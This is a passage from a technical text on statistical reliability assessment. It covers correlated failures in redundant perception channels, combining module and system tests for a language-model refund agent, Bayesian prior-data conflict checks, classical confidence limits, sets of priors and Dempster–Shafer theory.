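They first considered testing a car's perception directly on German roads, where there were about four deaths per billion kilometres in 2019. Their most favourable case requires the car to be ten times safer than human drivers, allows perception to cause half of the remaining deaths, and counts one labelled image every ten metres. Testing to 95% confidence would then take 15 billion kilometres, or 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

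| Approach | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Testing the whole perception system | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 52 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion |

If the channels fail independently, the amount of testing required falls by a factor of almost 30,000, but a correlation of 0.01 removes most of that reduction. The calculation treats each kilometre as one demand. If each image were a demand instead, two independent channels would need only about 5 million images, because both would have to fail on the same image rather than in the same kilometre. Part of the apparent reduction therefore depends on the choice of unit, and neither unit suits a failure that lasts several seconds.

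For the saving to be real, ρ must be no larger than about p, the failure probability of one channel. Let q be the failure probability allowed for the pair, so that p = √q. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate of it from N joint demands has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show that the correlation is below √q, the tester needs

z/√N ≤ √q, and therefore N ≥ z²/q,

where z depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence for an upper limit, z² is about 2.7. A direct test of the pair needs about 3/q demands, so proving low correlation takes roughly as much joint data as testing the whole system.

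This derivation uses a normal approximation, which is poor here because independent channels would produce only about three joint failures in that much data. But the conclusion does not depend on the approximation. If the correlation is at most p, the pair fails on at most about 2p² of demands. To show that, the zero-failure formula requires 3/(2p²) joint demands, half as many as the direct test, which is too small a reduction to help much.

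The result also does not depend on neural networks or cameras. Two cars could be identical except that a hidden cause in one disables both channels on one demand in a million. That cause has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 joint demands. Any method that uses only the pass/fail record, without further assumptions, will therefore usually fail to distinguish the cars.

Engineers can reduce the work of joint testing, but this limit still applies. Since ρ + p is the probability that the lidar fails when the camera has failed, they need to check the lidar only on demands where the camera failed. Showing that this probability is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 camera failures with no lidar failures among them, and a camera that fails once in 1,000 demands takes about 1.5 million demands to produce that many. Searching the logs for disagreements doesn't solve the problem, because the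 channels' outputs match when both miss the same pedestrian.

Smaller joint tests can support weaker claims. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the pair handles 10,000 joint demands without a simultaneous failure, then we can be 95% confident that both channels fail together at most three times in 10,000 demands. This corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.3 between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that the lowest correlations in their experiments would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten.

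### Different sensors and causal knowledge

Getting around the limit requires knowledge that does not come from counting failures. For example, engineers know that darkness affects cameras but not lidar, which supplies its own light. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically much more than views of a digit do. Such channels may well have a lower correlation than any in their experiments.

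Evaluators can use this knowledge by testing each channel separately in every relevant condition, multiplying the failure rates within each condition, and averaging the products over the operational profile. In the fog example, this gives the correct 0.25% instead of 0.09%. It requires enough tests of each channel in fog and in clear weather, but no joint tests. The calculation still assumes that the channels fail independently within a condition, and Gottschalk and colleagues' groups of similar difficulty are a reason to doubt that assumption.

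Physically different sensors can also share causes of failure unrelated to how they sense. The same people may have labelled the training data for both and left out pedestrians in wheelchairs. Both sensors may depend on one power supply or one clock. Engineers can often remove such a cause, or inject it to see what happens. But to support a claim of one failure in a million, they must also argue that no cause they have overlooked disables both channels that often.

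An assessor who is unsure of such an argument can still calculate the pair's expected failure probability by using the average value of ρ, because the formula for two channels is linear in ρ. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the channels are independent and thinks that ρ is 0.1 if they are not. The average ρ is then 0.01, and the expected failure probability is again 1.1 in 100,000. The assessor would have to be 99% sure of independence to bring it down to two in a million. Causal knowledge can therefore replace millions of tests only if the assessor has very good reason to trust it.

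The same problem arises when one language model checks another. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification, the organisation that checks the work should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots, because they license the same model or train on the same public data. A fixed rule can be a better second channel for the faults it covers. If the shop blocks every refund larger than the original payment, a misread customer message cannot cause such a refund, although a wrong payment amount in the database still can.

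Ghanem proposes measuring dependence directly for each pair, by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. Suppose the checker misses 3% of the improper payments in the shop's component test, which used payments that staff had sorted, but 15% of those that the shop's language model proposes. The ratio is five, so multiplying the model's error rate by 3% would understate the number of improper refunds by a factor of five.

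## What should be done when the parts and the whole give different answers?

In the refund agent's joint analysis, 18 successes in 20 complete cases agreed with the module tests, which had put the agent's reliability at about 0.887. Suppose the agent had instead handled only 12 of the 20 correctly. Based on the module tests, the probability of a result this poor was only about 0.3%.

The shop can still multiply the likelihoods as before, which gives a posterior with a mean of about 0.84 and a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.90. But the system tests alone, with a uniform prior on R, give a mean of 0.59 and an interval from 0.38 to 0.78. If the agent really worked 84% of the time, it would get 12 or fewer cases right in fewer than one in 100 runs of 20 cases. The system tests are therefore strong evidence against the combined estimate, but the shop couldn't tell this from the posterior alone.

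This happens because the posterior mean is a weighted average. The module tests carry as much weight as about 106 system tests, so the result is

(106/126) × 0.887 + (20/126) × 0.6 = 0.841.

Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, warn that such averaging gives "a false sense of certainty", because a small posterior variance suggests we know the answer more precisely than we do. Here the standard deviation is 0.032, compared with 0.028 when the agent got 18 cases right. That small increase occurs only because pass/fail results vary more when the success rate is further from 100%. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) describes the same problem in running systems whose components fail much earlier or later than past component tests suggested. Both papers recommend a set of priors, so that the range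 of answers widens when prior and data disagree.

The joint analysis also attributes some of the system's failures to the modules. It lowers the language model's estimated reliability from 95% to 93%, although nobody has traced a failure to it. If the agent's true reliability is 60%, the shop would need about 500 system tests to bring the agent's estimated reliability down to 65%. By then, the analysis would imply that the modules work only about 87% of the time on average, which contradicts their own test results.

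### Checking the prediction first

The shop can avoid this by checking whether the module tests predicted the system results before it combines them. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, define a prior-data conflict as a prior that puts most of its probability on values for which the observed data would be surprising. Their method has three steps:

1. Check the sampling model, which describes how the data arise for any given value of the unknown. For the 20 cases, it assumes independent tests with a constant chance of success. If all eight failures happened on one afternoon when the database was down, no single value of R describes the tests, and there is no point in checking the prior.
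2. Work out how probable the prior made each possible result. With Beta(94, 12) standing in for the module evidence, the probability of k successes is C(20, k) B(94 + k, 32 − k)/B(94, 12), where B is the beta function.
3. Add up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable than the observed one. For 12 successes, these are the results from 0 to 12, and the sum is 0.27%.

The sum is a P-value that allows for both luck in the 20 tests and uncertainty about R. The observed success rate of 60% is more than nine prior standard deviations below the mean of R, but only 3.7 standard deviations below the mean predicted for 20 tests. In Evans and Moshonov's example, a Beta(5, 20) prior predicts about two successes in ten trials. The P-value is 0.0001 for nine successes and 0.74 for one.

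Some statisticians see no need for such a check when a prior expresses someone's honest beliefs, because a conflict would not oblige that person to give them up. Evans and Moshonov reply that knowing about the conflict is still useful, especially if other people will rely on the analysis. Most safety claims are meant for other people to rely on.

For some kinds of data, the P-value depends on how the analyst summarises them. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this by measuring how far the data move the posterior away from the prior. This refinement is unnecessary for the shop's pass/fail counts.

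A conflict matters in practice if it makes the estimate depend heavily on the prior. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) notes that small changes to a prior can have large effects when there is a conflict. Suppose the shop decides to give the module tests only a quarter of their weight. This changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point if the agent got 18 cases right, but lowers it by eight points, from 0.84 to 0.76, if the agent got 12 right.

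Evans and Moshonov also point out that enough data will eventually overcome a bad prior but cannot correct a wrong sampling model. The shop's prior for R comes from 300 module tests and the series formula, rather than from opinion alone. If the formula is wrong, more tests of both kinds will only make the contradiction clearer.

### Finding the cause

A small P-value does not show what went wrong. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that priors, the form of the likelihood and structural assumptions can all conflict with the data or with one another. For the refund agent, there are five main possible causes.

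| Possible cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Chance | A fresh batch of system tests goes as the module tests predicted |
| Different test conditions | A module fails more often on inputs recorded from complete cases than it did in its own test |
| Wrong structure function | The logs trace failures to something that the formula leaves out |
| Failures that arise only on assembly | Every module's output would pass its own test, but the refund is still wrong |
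| Artefact of the priors | Other reasonable priors, with the same data, remove the disagreement |

Correlated failures are not on the list because, at the modules' estimated failure rates, they cannot bring the agent's reliability below the 88.2% calculated earlier.

The P-value of 0.3% is not the probability that the result was due to chance. Someone who monitors 50 sound agents has about a 13% chance of seeing at least one result this surprising. The simplest response is to run 20 more cases. The agent has a 92% chance of succeeding on at least 16 of them if the module tests were accurate, but only a 5% chance if its reliability is 60%.

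To check whether a module was tested under different conditions from those in complete cases, the shop can apply the same predictive check to each module separately. Retrieval failed on 2 of 100 demands in its own test. Based on that result, the probability of five retrieval failures in the 20 complete cases is about 0.1%. If the logs show that many, the shop should look at how the test queries differ from those in complete cases. If the language model and checker failed about as often as predicted, their tests are less likely to explain the disagreement.

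The logs can also show that the structure function is wrong. The series formula has no factor for the payment tool, so it is correct only if the tool never fails. If the tool timed out on six of the eight failed cases, the shop needs to add a fourth factor for the tool's reliability, which it can estimate by testing the tool.

If the agent used last year's refund policy and each module handled it consistently, the failure came from combining the modules. Haselgruber and Mayrhofer (2022), in *Consideration of prior information generated by component tests*, explain that tests at low levels of a system generally cannot fully cover failures that depend on integration. In an example from car transmissions, they use component results as a prior only for specific failure mechanisms. The shop could likewise use its retrieval tests to predict how often retrieval finds the wrong document, but not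 how often a document that looks right is out of date.

### When the priors create the disagreement

Priors that look neutral for each module can be far from neutral for the system. Suppose an agent has ten modules in series and each passes 100 of 100 tests. With a uniform prior, each module has a posterior of Beta(101, 1) and a mean of 101/102, or 99.0%. The mean for the system is

(101/102)¹⁰ = 0.906.

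The agent's expected failure rate under this analysis is therefore more than 9%, although no module has failed in 1,000 tests. If the developer had instead run the complete agent 100 times without a failure and put a uniform prior on R itself, the posterior mean of R would be 0.990.

The difference comes from the prior that the module priors induce on the whole system. A uniform prior on a module has a mean of one half, so ten of them give the system a mean of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Before any tests, the induced prior puts the probability that the agent works more than half the time at about four in a billion, which nobody who builds an agent believes. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), acts roughly like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so ten modules add ten imaginary failures to the system.

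This can produce a conflict even if all the tests are sound. Evans and Moshonov show that a uniform prior on a success probability can never conflict with a count of successes, because it makes every count equally probable. But uniform priors on ten modules do not give a uniform prior on the system. After the 100 clean tests of each module, the developer's analysis would give the complete agent only a 0.1% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so if it did pass them, the result would seem suspiciously good given the tests of its parts.

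The artefact grows with the number of modules and shrinks with the number of tests per module. The developer can largely remove it by giving each module a Beta(1, 0.1) prior, so that the ten modules share one imaginary failure. This raises the estimate from 0.906 to 0.990. For the refund agent, sharing one imaginary failure among its three modules would raise the prediction from 0.887 to 0.904. That would make 12 successes even more surprising, so the uniform priors do not explain the agent's poor result.

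Engineers assessing space launches encountered the same problem in the 1990s. *The failure of Bayes system reliability inference* (Philipson, 1996) showed that Bayesian analyses of the same test data at different levels of a system generally give inconsistent results. *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation* (Philipson, 2008) called this a fundamental logical problem. According to *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021), Philipson suggested restructuring Bayesian inference, but other researchers did not accept that the inconsistency discredits it.

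Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, attributes the discrepancy to the priors. In his example, a series system of two components undergoes ten tests, in which the first component fails once and the second never fails. The system's mean failure probability is 23.6% with uniform priors on the components, but 16.7% with a uniform prior on the system. Guarro concludes that an assessor cannot claim complete ignorance at both levels, because the priors for the components determine the prior for the system.

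When Guarro uses the induced prior at the system level, the two analyses almost agree. He attributes the small remaining gap to an approximation in his calculation, but the gap remains in an exact calculation (23.6% and 23.9%) because the system-level analysis leaves out which component failed. Johnson (2010), in *Bayesian aggregation error?*, argues that Bayesian models would be aberrant only if such differences did not exist.

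### When analyses at both levels agree

In the 1990s, Bier, and then Azaiez and Bier, worked out when the two analyses agree exactly, a property they called perfect aggregation. One analysis updates each module's prior with that module's results and then combines the posteriors. The other combines the priors into the induced prior and updates it with the system's results alone.

Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, states the condition for a series in which each stage sees only the cases that passed the stage before. The analyses agree for all possible data if and only if every prior is a beta distribution, Beta(cᵢ, dᵢ), and

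cᵢ = cᵢ₊₁ + dᵢ₊₁

for each stage except the last. In terms of imaginary tests, the successes of one stage must equal the total number of tests of the next. The priors then look like the record of one earlier experiment in which the same cases went through the whole chain. With two stages, the product of the two reliabilities has the distribution Beta(c₂, d₁ + d₂), so only the total number of failures matters, not which stage caused them. Uniform priors don't meet the condition, because it would require 1 = 1 + 1.

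Azaiez illustrates the consequences with a consulting firm that accepts a request only if four experts approve it in turn. Of six earlier requests, two passed all four experts. The system-level analysis gives a mean acceptance probability of 22.4%. If the third expert made all four rejections, the expert-level analysis gives 19.1%, and if the fourth made them all, it gives 26.7%. A firm that considers only requests with at least a 25% chance of acceptance would therefore, using the expert-level analysis, consider a new request if the fourth expert had made the rejections, but not if the third had.

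*Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, a 1996 article by Azaiez and Bier, concludes that some disagreement is almost inevitable and derives bounds on its size. In Azaiez's example, the highest and lowest expert-level answers are 7.6 percentage points apart, and the largest possible error is 4.3 points. An analyst can calculate these bounds before diagnosing every failure. The effect is tiny for the refund agent, where the joint analysis gives an estimate of about 0.84 whichever module caused the eight failures.

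### Reconciling two priors for one quantity

Sometimes people know more about the whole than about its parts. Guarro gives the example of large American launch vehicles. A failure probability between 1% and 10% per mission is easy to defend for these vehicles, but engineers have no comparable range for a check valve. An assessor may then have two priors for the system, a direct one from experience with similar systems and an induced one from the modules.

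Bayesian melding combines them into one. *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) gives the usual formula, called logarithmic pooling. If p*(R) is the induced prior and p(R) the direct one, the melded prior is

p̃(R) ∝ p*(R)^α p(R)^(1−α),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the induced prior. The method also adjusts the priors of the modules so that they imply the melded prior for the system. Guo, Li and Jin (2018), in *System reliability assessment with multilevel information using the Bayesian melding method*, apply it to systems with priors and data at both levels, and compare it with linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the two priors.

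The ten-module agent shows how much the choice of pooling method can matter. Suppose the direct prior is uniform and both priors get equal weight. After the 1,000 successful module tests, logarithmic pooling gives a mean of 0.947, between 0.906 from the induced prior and 0.990 from the direct prior. Linear pooling gives 0.990 because the induced prior assigned almost no probability to 1,000 successes, so the data shift nearly all the weight to the direct prior.

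*Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) extends the approach to joining whole models, but advises against melding when the priors conflict substantially. This makes the ten-module agent a poor candidate, and its developer would do better to replace the uniform module priors. Melding would not resolve the refund agent's conflict either, because there two sets of test results disagree, and a compromise between them would not explain the eight failures.

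### Giving the module tests less weight

If the shop doubts that its module tests represent real use, it can count each one as a fraction of a test. Counting each as a quarter of a test replaces Beta(94, 12) with Beta(23.5, 3), which has the same mean but is much less certain. The 12 successes then bring the estimate down to 0.76, or to 0.70 if each module test counts as a tenth.

The shop has to apply the discount to the system's distribution, or correct the module priors first. If it multiplies each module's successes and failures by a quarter but leaves the uniform priors unchanged, the imaginary failures in those priors count for four times as much relative to the real tests. The predicted reliability then falls from 0.887 to 0.818 before the shop has run any complete cases.

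The shop also shouldn't tailor the discount to the results. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence* recommends replacing a conflicting prior with a weaker one from a hierarchy that does not depend on the observed data, and moving up the hierarchy until the conflict disappears. Even with the module tests at a tenth of their weight, the probability of 12 or fewer successes is only 3.5%, so the shop would have to discard almost all of its module evidence.

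Another option is a mixture prior, in which the data determine how much to discount the module tests. Suppose the shop is 90% confident in the prediction from the module tests and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are no guide at all, in which case it uses a uniform prior on R. After 18 successes, its confidence in the module tests rises to 98%, and the estimate is 0.89, the same as before. After 12 successes, its confidence falls to 28%, and the estimate is 0.66. The mixture barely changes the estimate if the system tests agree with the module tests, and gives the system tests much more weight if they don't. But the mean of 0.66 averages two quite different possibilities, that the agent's reliability is close to 0.84 and that it is close to 0.59.

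Discounting the module tests makes the reliability estimate from them less certain but doesn't raise or lower it. This is reasonable if the estimate could be either too high or too low. If the test cases were too easy, the estimate should also be lowered.

### Modelling the difference in conditions

A more specific model gives each module two success rates, one in its own test and one in the assembled system, and estimates the difference between them. Reese and colleagues' hierarchical model does this for tests of varying harshness. The shop might assume, for example, that moving from the test to real use divides every module's odds of success by the same unknown factor.

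That factor would have to be about 4.5 to explain a system success rate of 60%, which would mean the modules' failure rates rose from 3–5% to 12–19%. If the checker's test alone was unrealistic, the checker would have to fail on about 35% of real cases instead of 4%. The shop can easily check either explanation by running 100 inputs recorded from complete cases through each module.

Without such tests, the 20 system results cannot show which module's conditions changed, or whether conditions were the problem at all. The model would then have to rely on its prior to estimate how much each possible cause contributed. When the tests are available, the model is clearly better than discounting, because it uses the easy tests for what they measured and corrects the bias they introduced.

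### Adding an interaction factor

If the modules behave as tested but the agent still fails, the series formula needs another term. The simplest interaction factor is a number q between 0 and 1, so that

R = r₁r₂r₃q.

Here q is the probability that the agent succeeds when all three modules have met the standards of their own tests. If q is 1, the series formula holds. If q is 0.9, one in ten such cases fails for a reason no module test could detect.

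Suppose the shop has no idea how large q is and gives it a uniform prior. Before any system tests, the mean of R is about 0.44, half the estimate from the module tests alone. After 12 successes in 20, it is about 0.59, and the mean of q is about 0.67. The estimates for the individual modules hardly change, because q accounts for the unexpected failures. The drawback is that the estimate of R is lower and less certain even when the module and system tests agree. After 18 successes, the mean is about 0.82 instead of 0.89, and the standard deviation is 0.062 instead of 0.028.

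The table compares the remedies.

| Treatment of the module tests | Mean after 12 of 20 | Mean after 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, series formula | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| A quarter of their weight | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| A tenth of their weight | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mixture, 90% confidence | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Interaction factor, prior mean 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Interaction factor, uniform prior | 0.59 | 0.82 |
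| Ignored, uniform prior on R | 0.59 | 0.86 |

With a uniform prior on q, the module tests can only lower the estimate from the system tests alone. They set an upper limit on the system's reliability, because the agent cannot work more often than r₁r₂r₃, but no lower limit, because q could be close to zero however good the modules are. Even if the shop knew that its modules never failed, 18 successes in 20 system tests would give an estimate of only 0.86.

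An informative prior on q can limit how far a poor result on the whole system lowers the estimate. The fifth row of the table uses Beta(19, 1), under which assembly spoils about 5% of otherwise successful cases on average. This prior gives a better estimate when the tests agree, but 12 successes now lower the estimate only to 0.76. The shop would need experience with similar agents to justify such a prior, because the module tests contain no information about q.

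Logged runs of the complete agent measure q more directly. If the logs show that all three modules met their own standards in 18 of the 20 cases, and that 12 of those 18 ended in the right refund, a uniform prior gives a Beta(13, 7) posterior for q, with a mean of 0.65. Without logs, the shop cannot distinguish a low q from module tests that were too easy, because both lower R in the same way, so it would not know whether to repair a module or the connections between modules.

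The cap also depends on the assumption that q cannot exceed 1. But q can exceed 1 if we define it more loosely, as the system's reliability divided by the product of the module reliabilities. In the earlier example of a detector and a tracker, q was 0.9335/0.9215, or 1.013, because the tracker corrected some of the detector's errors. Correlated failures could raise q to about 1.07 in the refund agent, and module tests that are harsher than real use also raise it.

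If the shop rules out such values and the agent then succeeds on all 20 cases, the model with a uniform prior on q gives an estimate of 0.86. The series formula would give 0.905, and the system tests alone would give 0.955. An analyst who expects modules to correct one another's errors should therefore let q range up to 1/(r₁r₂r₃), the value at which the system never fails. Alternatively, the analyst could use a term such as Wilson and colleagues' β, which can raise or lower the odds of success.

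## Which methods combine evidence without relying on a single prior?

The remedies in the previous section gave estimates from 0.59 to 0.84 from the same 12 successes in 20 cases, depending largely on the prior the shop chose. Classical confidence limits use no prior, robust Bayesian methods use a set of priors, and Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. To compare them, suppose the shop will release its refund agent only if the agent handles at least 80% of cases correctly.

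### Confidence limits from module tests

A procedure for computing a 95% lower confidence limit gives a result at or below the true reliability at least 95% of the time. For one module with F failures in N tests, the limit is the 5th percentile of Beta(N − F, F + 1). There is no formula this simple for a system of several modules, because many combinations of module reliabilities give the same system reliability R.

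The Lindstrom–Madden method, which appeared in a 1962 textbook, replaces a series system with one imaginary module. Michalowicz (1984), in *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability*, sets out the steps for weapon systems. For the refund agent they are:

1. Multiply the observed success rates: 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.913.
2. Take the smallest number of tests that any module received, which is 100.
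3. Calculate the equivalent number of failures: 100 × (1 − 0.913) = 8.7.
4. Find the limit for a single module that failed 8.7 times in 100 tests.

The Lindstrom–Madden limit is 0.865 at 90% confidence and 0.851 at 95%, so the module tests alone would satisfy the shop's requirement. The 5th percentile of the Bayesian posterior with uniform module priors is lower, at about 0.83. The 95% Lindstrom–Madden limit is the 5th percentile of Beta(91.3, 9.7), whose mean, 0.904, is also the estimate when the three modules share one imaginary failure instead of having one each.

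The difference is much larger for the agent with ten modules that each passed 100 of 100 tests. The method treats the agent as one module with 100 clean tests and gives a 95% limit of 0.970, whereas the 5th percentile with uniform module priors is about 0.856. The 0.970 limit is exact here because the chance of 1,000 clean module tests is R¹⁰⁰, no matter how the unreliability is divided among independent modules.

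When components have different numbers of tests, the method doesn't use all of the evidence. In one of Michalowicz's examples, three components had 25, 50 and 63 tests and a combined success rate of 0.96. The method treats this as one failure in 25 tests, which gives a 90% limit of 0.853. If the shop tested retrieval another 1,000 times, the agent would still count as having 100 tests.

Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, compared the Lindstrom–Madden method with the best possible limit, which Buehler defined in 1957. Buehler's procedure ranks every possible set of module results from best to worst. The limit is the lowest system reliability at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of at least 5%. This is hard to compute with more than two modules, and the refund agent's module tests alone have 101³ possible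 results, or about a million. Harris and Soms proved that, under common rankings, the Lindstrom–Madden limit is never higher than Buehler's, and that the two are equal if the equivalent number of failures is a whole number. Their bounds put Buehler's limit for the refund agent between 0.851 and 0.860, so using the Lindstrom–Madden method lowers the limit by less than one percentage point.

For redundant systems, the method relies heavily on the assumption that components fail independently, which separate tests of the components cannot check. In an example from Michalowicz, three redundant components had 10, 20 and 30 tests, with three failures in total. His procedure treats these 60 tests as equivalent to 1,192.5 system tests without a failure, which gives a 90% lower confidence limit of 0.998 on the system's reliability.

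### Why system tests are hard to add

Buehler's procedure requires a ranking of all possible results. Once the shop also runs complete cases, the ranking is not obvious. For example, the shop has to decide whether nine module failures with 18 successes in 20 cases are better or worse than twelve module failures with 20 successes, and different rankings give different limits. A Bayesian analysis doesn't need a separate ranking, because the likelihood determines how to weigh the module results against the complete cases.

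The shop could add its 20 complete cases to the 100 equivalent tests. If 18 of the 20 succeed, this gives 10.7 failures in 120 tests and a 95% limit of about 0.86. If only 12 succeed, the limit is still about 0.80, so pooling hides the conflict, just as a single prior does.

*The Assessment of System and Component Reliabilities* (Easterling, 1970) offered a more principled approximation. It starts from the maximum likelihood estimate, the reliability that makes the observed results most probable, and approximates the estimate's mean and variance. The paper does this for component results alone and for component and system results together. But the approximation comes from large-sample theory, and *Point and Interval Estimation of Series System Reliability Using Small Data Sets* (Willits, 1994) notes that a version used by the US Air Force often fails with small samples.

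Willits was looking for a replacement estimation method because budget cuts meant that some new weapons would have fewer than ten test results. He simulated 32 series systems and compared classical and Bayesian estimates. He found the Bayesian estimates preferable if each component's prior mean was within 20% of the component's true reliability, and recommended Lindstrom–Madden limits otherwise. For a module that works 95% of the time, the prior mean must be above 0.76, which rules out a uniform prior because its mean is 0.5.

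No classical method is best for every system. *Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability* simulated 20 systems and found that the bootstrap generally did best for highly reliable, redundant ones. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the estimate varies. If a module has never failed, every new sample is also free of failures, so the module appears perfect. In *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, Leemis solves this by giving such modules a beta prior. So a classical method may still need a prior when the modules are very reliable.

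### Updating a set of priors

A robust Bayesian analysis keeps the prior but replaces each exact number in it with a range. It is convenient to describe a prior Beta(a, b) by its mean y and its strength n = a + b, the number of tests that it is worth. After s successes in N tests, the posterior mean is

(ny + s)/(n + N),

and the posterior strength is n + N.

Suppose the shop thinks y is between 0.85 and 0.92, a range that covers the estimates from the module tests under different priors. It is unsure how relevant those tests are, so it counts them as worth between 10 and 100 complete cases. It then updates every prior in the set and reports the lowest and highest posterior means.

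| Complete cases | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.070 |
| 18 of 20 succeed | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| 12 of 20 succeed | 0.683 | 0.867 | 0.183 |
| 20 of 20 succeed | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.098 |

With 18 successes, both ends of the interval come from priors with a strength of 100. With 12, the lowest mean comes from a prior with a strength of 10, which the data shift easily, and the highest from one with a strength of 100, which they shift less. The interval after 12 successes is more than twice as wide as it was before the shop ran any cases. It also widens after 20 successes, because that result is surprisingly good.

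Walter and Coolen give a formula that separates the two sources of width. If n₁ and n₂ are the lowest and highest strengths, y₁ and y₂ the lowest and highest prior means, and D the distance from the observed success rate to the nearest prior mean in the range, the width is

n₂(y₂ − y₁)/(n₂ + N) + D × N(n₂ − n₁)/[(n₁ + N)(n₂ + N)].

After 12 successes, D is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and the two terms are 0.058 and 0.125. The second term is zero if the observed rate lies inside the prior range or if n₁ = n₂, so a set of priors that all have the same strength cannot reveal a conflict. With a fixed strength of 100, the interval after 12 successes would run from 0.808 to 0.867, the same width as after 18.

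Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, suggest a lowest prior strength of 1 or 2. Their rule of thumb for the highest is that setting it equal to the number of tests halves the interval when the prior and data do not conflict. The shop's maximum of 100 is five times its number of complete cases, so the interval shrank by only a sixth. Walter and Coolen refine the method by replacing the rectangular range of means and strengths with a boat-shaped one, which narrows the interval further when the prior and data agree especially well.

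These intervals contain only the posterior means, and each posterior has its own spread. The lowest 5th percentile among these posteriors is about 0.78 after 18 successes and 0.54 after 12.

An assessor who knows almost nothing can let y range from just above 0 to just below 1. Walter and colleagues consider this a more natural expression of ignorance than a uniform prior. But it can produce a wide range of results when a system has many modules. For the ten-module agent, with a strength of 2 for each module's prior, the mean reliability after 1,000 clean module tests could be anywhere from 0.82 to almost 1. Uniform priors give 0.906, which is within that range. The set of priors therefore shows how much the choice of module priors affects the result, but doesn't remove that effect.

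### The survival signature

To apply sets of priors to more complicated systems, Walter and colleagues use the survival signature, which Coolen and Coolen-Maturi introduced in 2012. It is a shorter form of the structure function for systems with several components of the same type. If a system has K types of component, Φ(l₁, …, l_K) is the probability that it works when exactly l₁ components of the first type work, l₂ of the second, and so on. The system's reliability is then

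R = Σ Φ(l₁, …, l_K) × P(exactly l₁, …, l_K components work),

where the sum runs over all possible counts.

One of their examples is a simplified car brake. A master cylinder activates four wheel cylinders, which each press one brake pad, and a handbrake acts directly on two of the pads. The car brakes if at least one pad is pressed. The ten components can work or fail in 1,024 combinations, but the signature needs only 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 entries. If the master cylinder, one wheel cylinder and one pad work and the handbrake does not, Φ is 0.25, because the working pad has a one in four chance of being on the same wheel as the working cylinder.

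The signature depends only on how the components are connected, so engineers can calculate it once and use it with any test data. It also makes the bounds easier to find. In a system where repairing a component never causes a failure, the lowest system reliability comes from using the lowest prior mean for every component type. In systems of learned modules, repairing a component can cause a failure, as it did in the captioning program.

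The formula can in principle account for any dependence between components through the probability of the counts. But Walter and colleagues assume that components of different types fail independently, and that components of the same type fail independently once their shared reliability is known. The second assumption would be a poor one for several copies of the same camera detector.

### What happened in the brake example

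*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* applies sets of priors to a brake that is already in use. The prior mean lifetime ranged from 8 to 10 units of time for wheel cylinders and from 3 to 4 for pads. In each of three invented cases, the same two wheel cylinders and two pads failed, and only the timing differed.

| Case | Wheel cylinders failed at | Pads failed at | Observed until | Bounds on the brake's future reliability |
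|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 6 and 7 | 3 and 4 | 8 | Narrowest |
| Surprisingly early | 1 and 2 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 2 | Wider |
| Surprisingly late | 11 and 12 | 8 and 9 | 12 | Widest |

Early failures had less effect than late ones, partly because observation stopped at time 2, when there was still little data. The late failures suggested that the components were more reliable than the prior predicted, but they contradicted the prior so strongly that the bounds became very wide.

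A conflict in one component does not always matter for the system. In another invented example, Walter and colleagues let one type of component last longer than its prior suggested. The conflict for that component extended well beyond time 4, but the bounds for the whole system were within their prior range after time 2.6. Engineers can use this comparison to decide which prior to reconsider. *Robust Bayesian Reliability* adds that they can use the widened set only to detect a conflict and then revise the model, without basing their conclusions on the set.

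### Dempster–Shafer theory

Arthur Dempster laid the foundations of this theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. An assessor lists the possible answers to a question and distributes a total belief mass of 1 among sets of them. Here the possible answers are "adequate", meaning that the agent's R is at least 0.8, and "inadequate". Mass on the set containing both answers is uncommitted. The belief in an answer is the mass on the set containing only that answer, and its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. Ordinary probability is the special case with no uncommitted mass.

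The theory has no fixed rule for turning test results into masses. Shafer suggested making the plausibility of a value equal to its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood. For 12 successes in 20, the likelihood is highest at R = 0.6. At R = 0.8, the best-fitting value for an adequate agent, it is 12.3% as high. So "adequate" has a plausibility of 0.123, and "inadequate" receives the remaining mass of 0.877. The rest of the table comes from the same calculation, with the module tests represented as 8.7 failures in 100.

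| Evidence | Adequate | Inadequate | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
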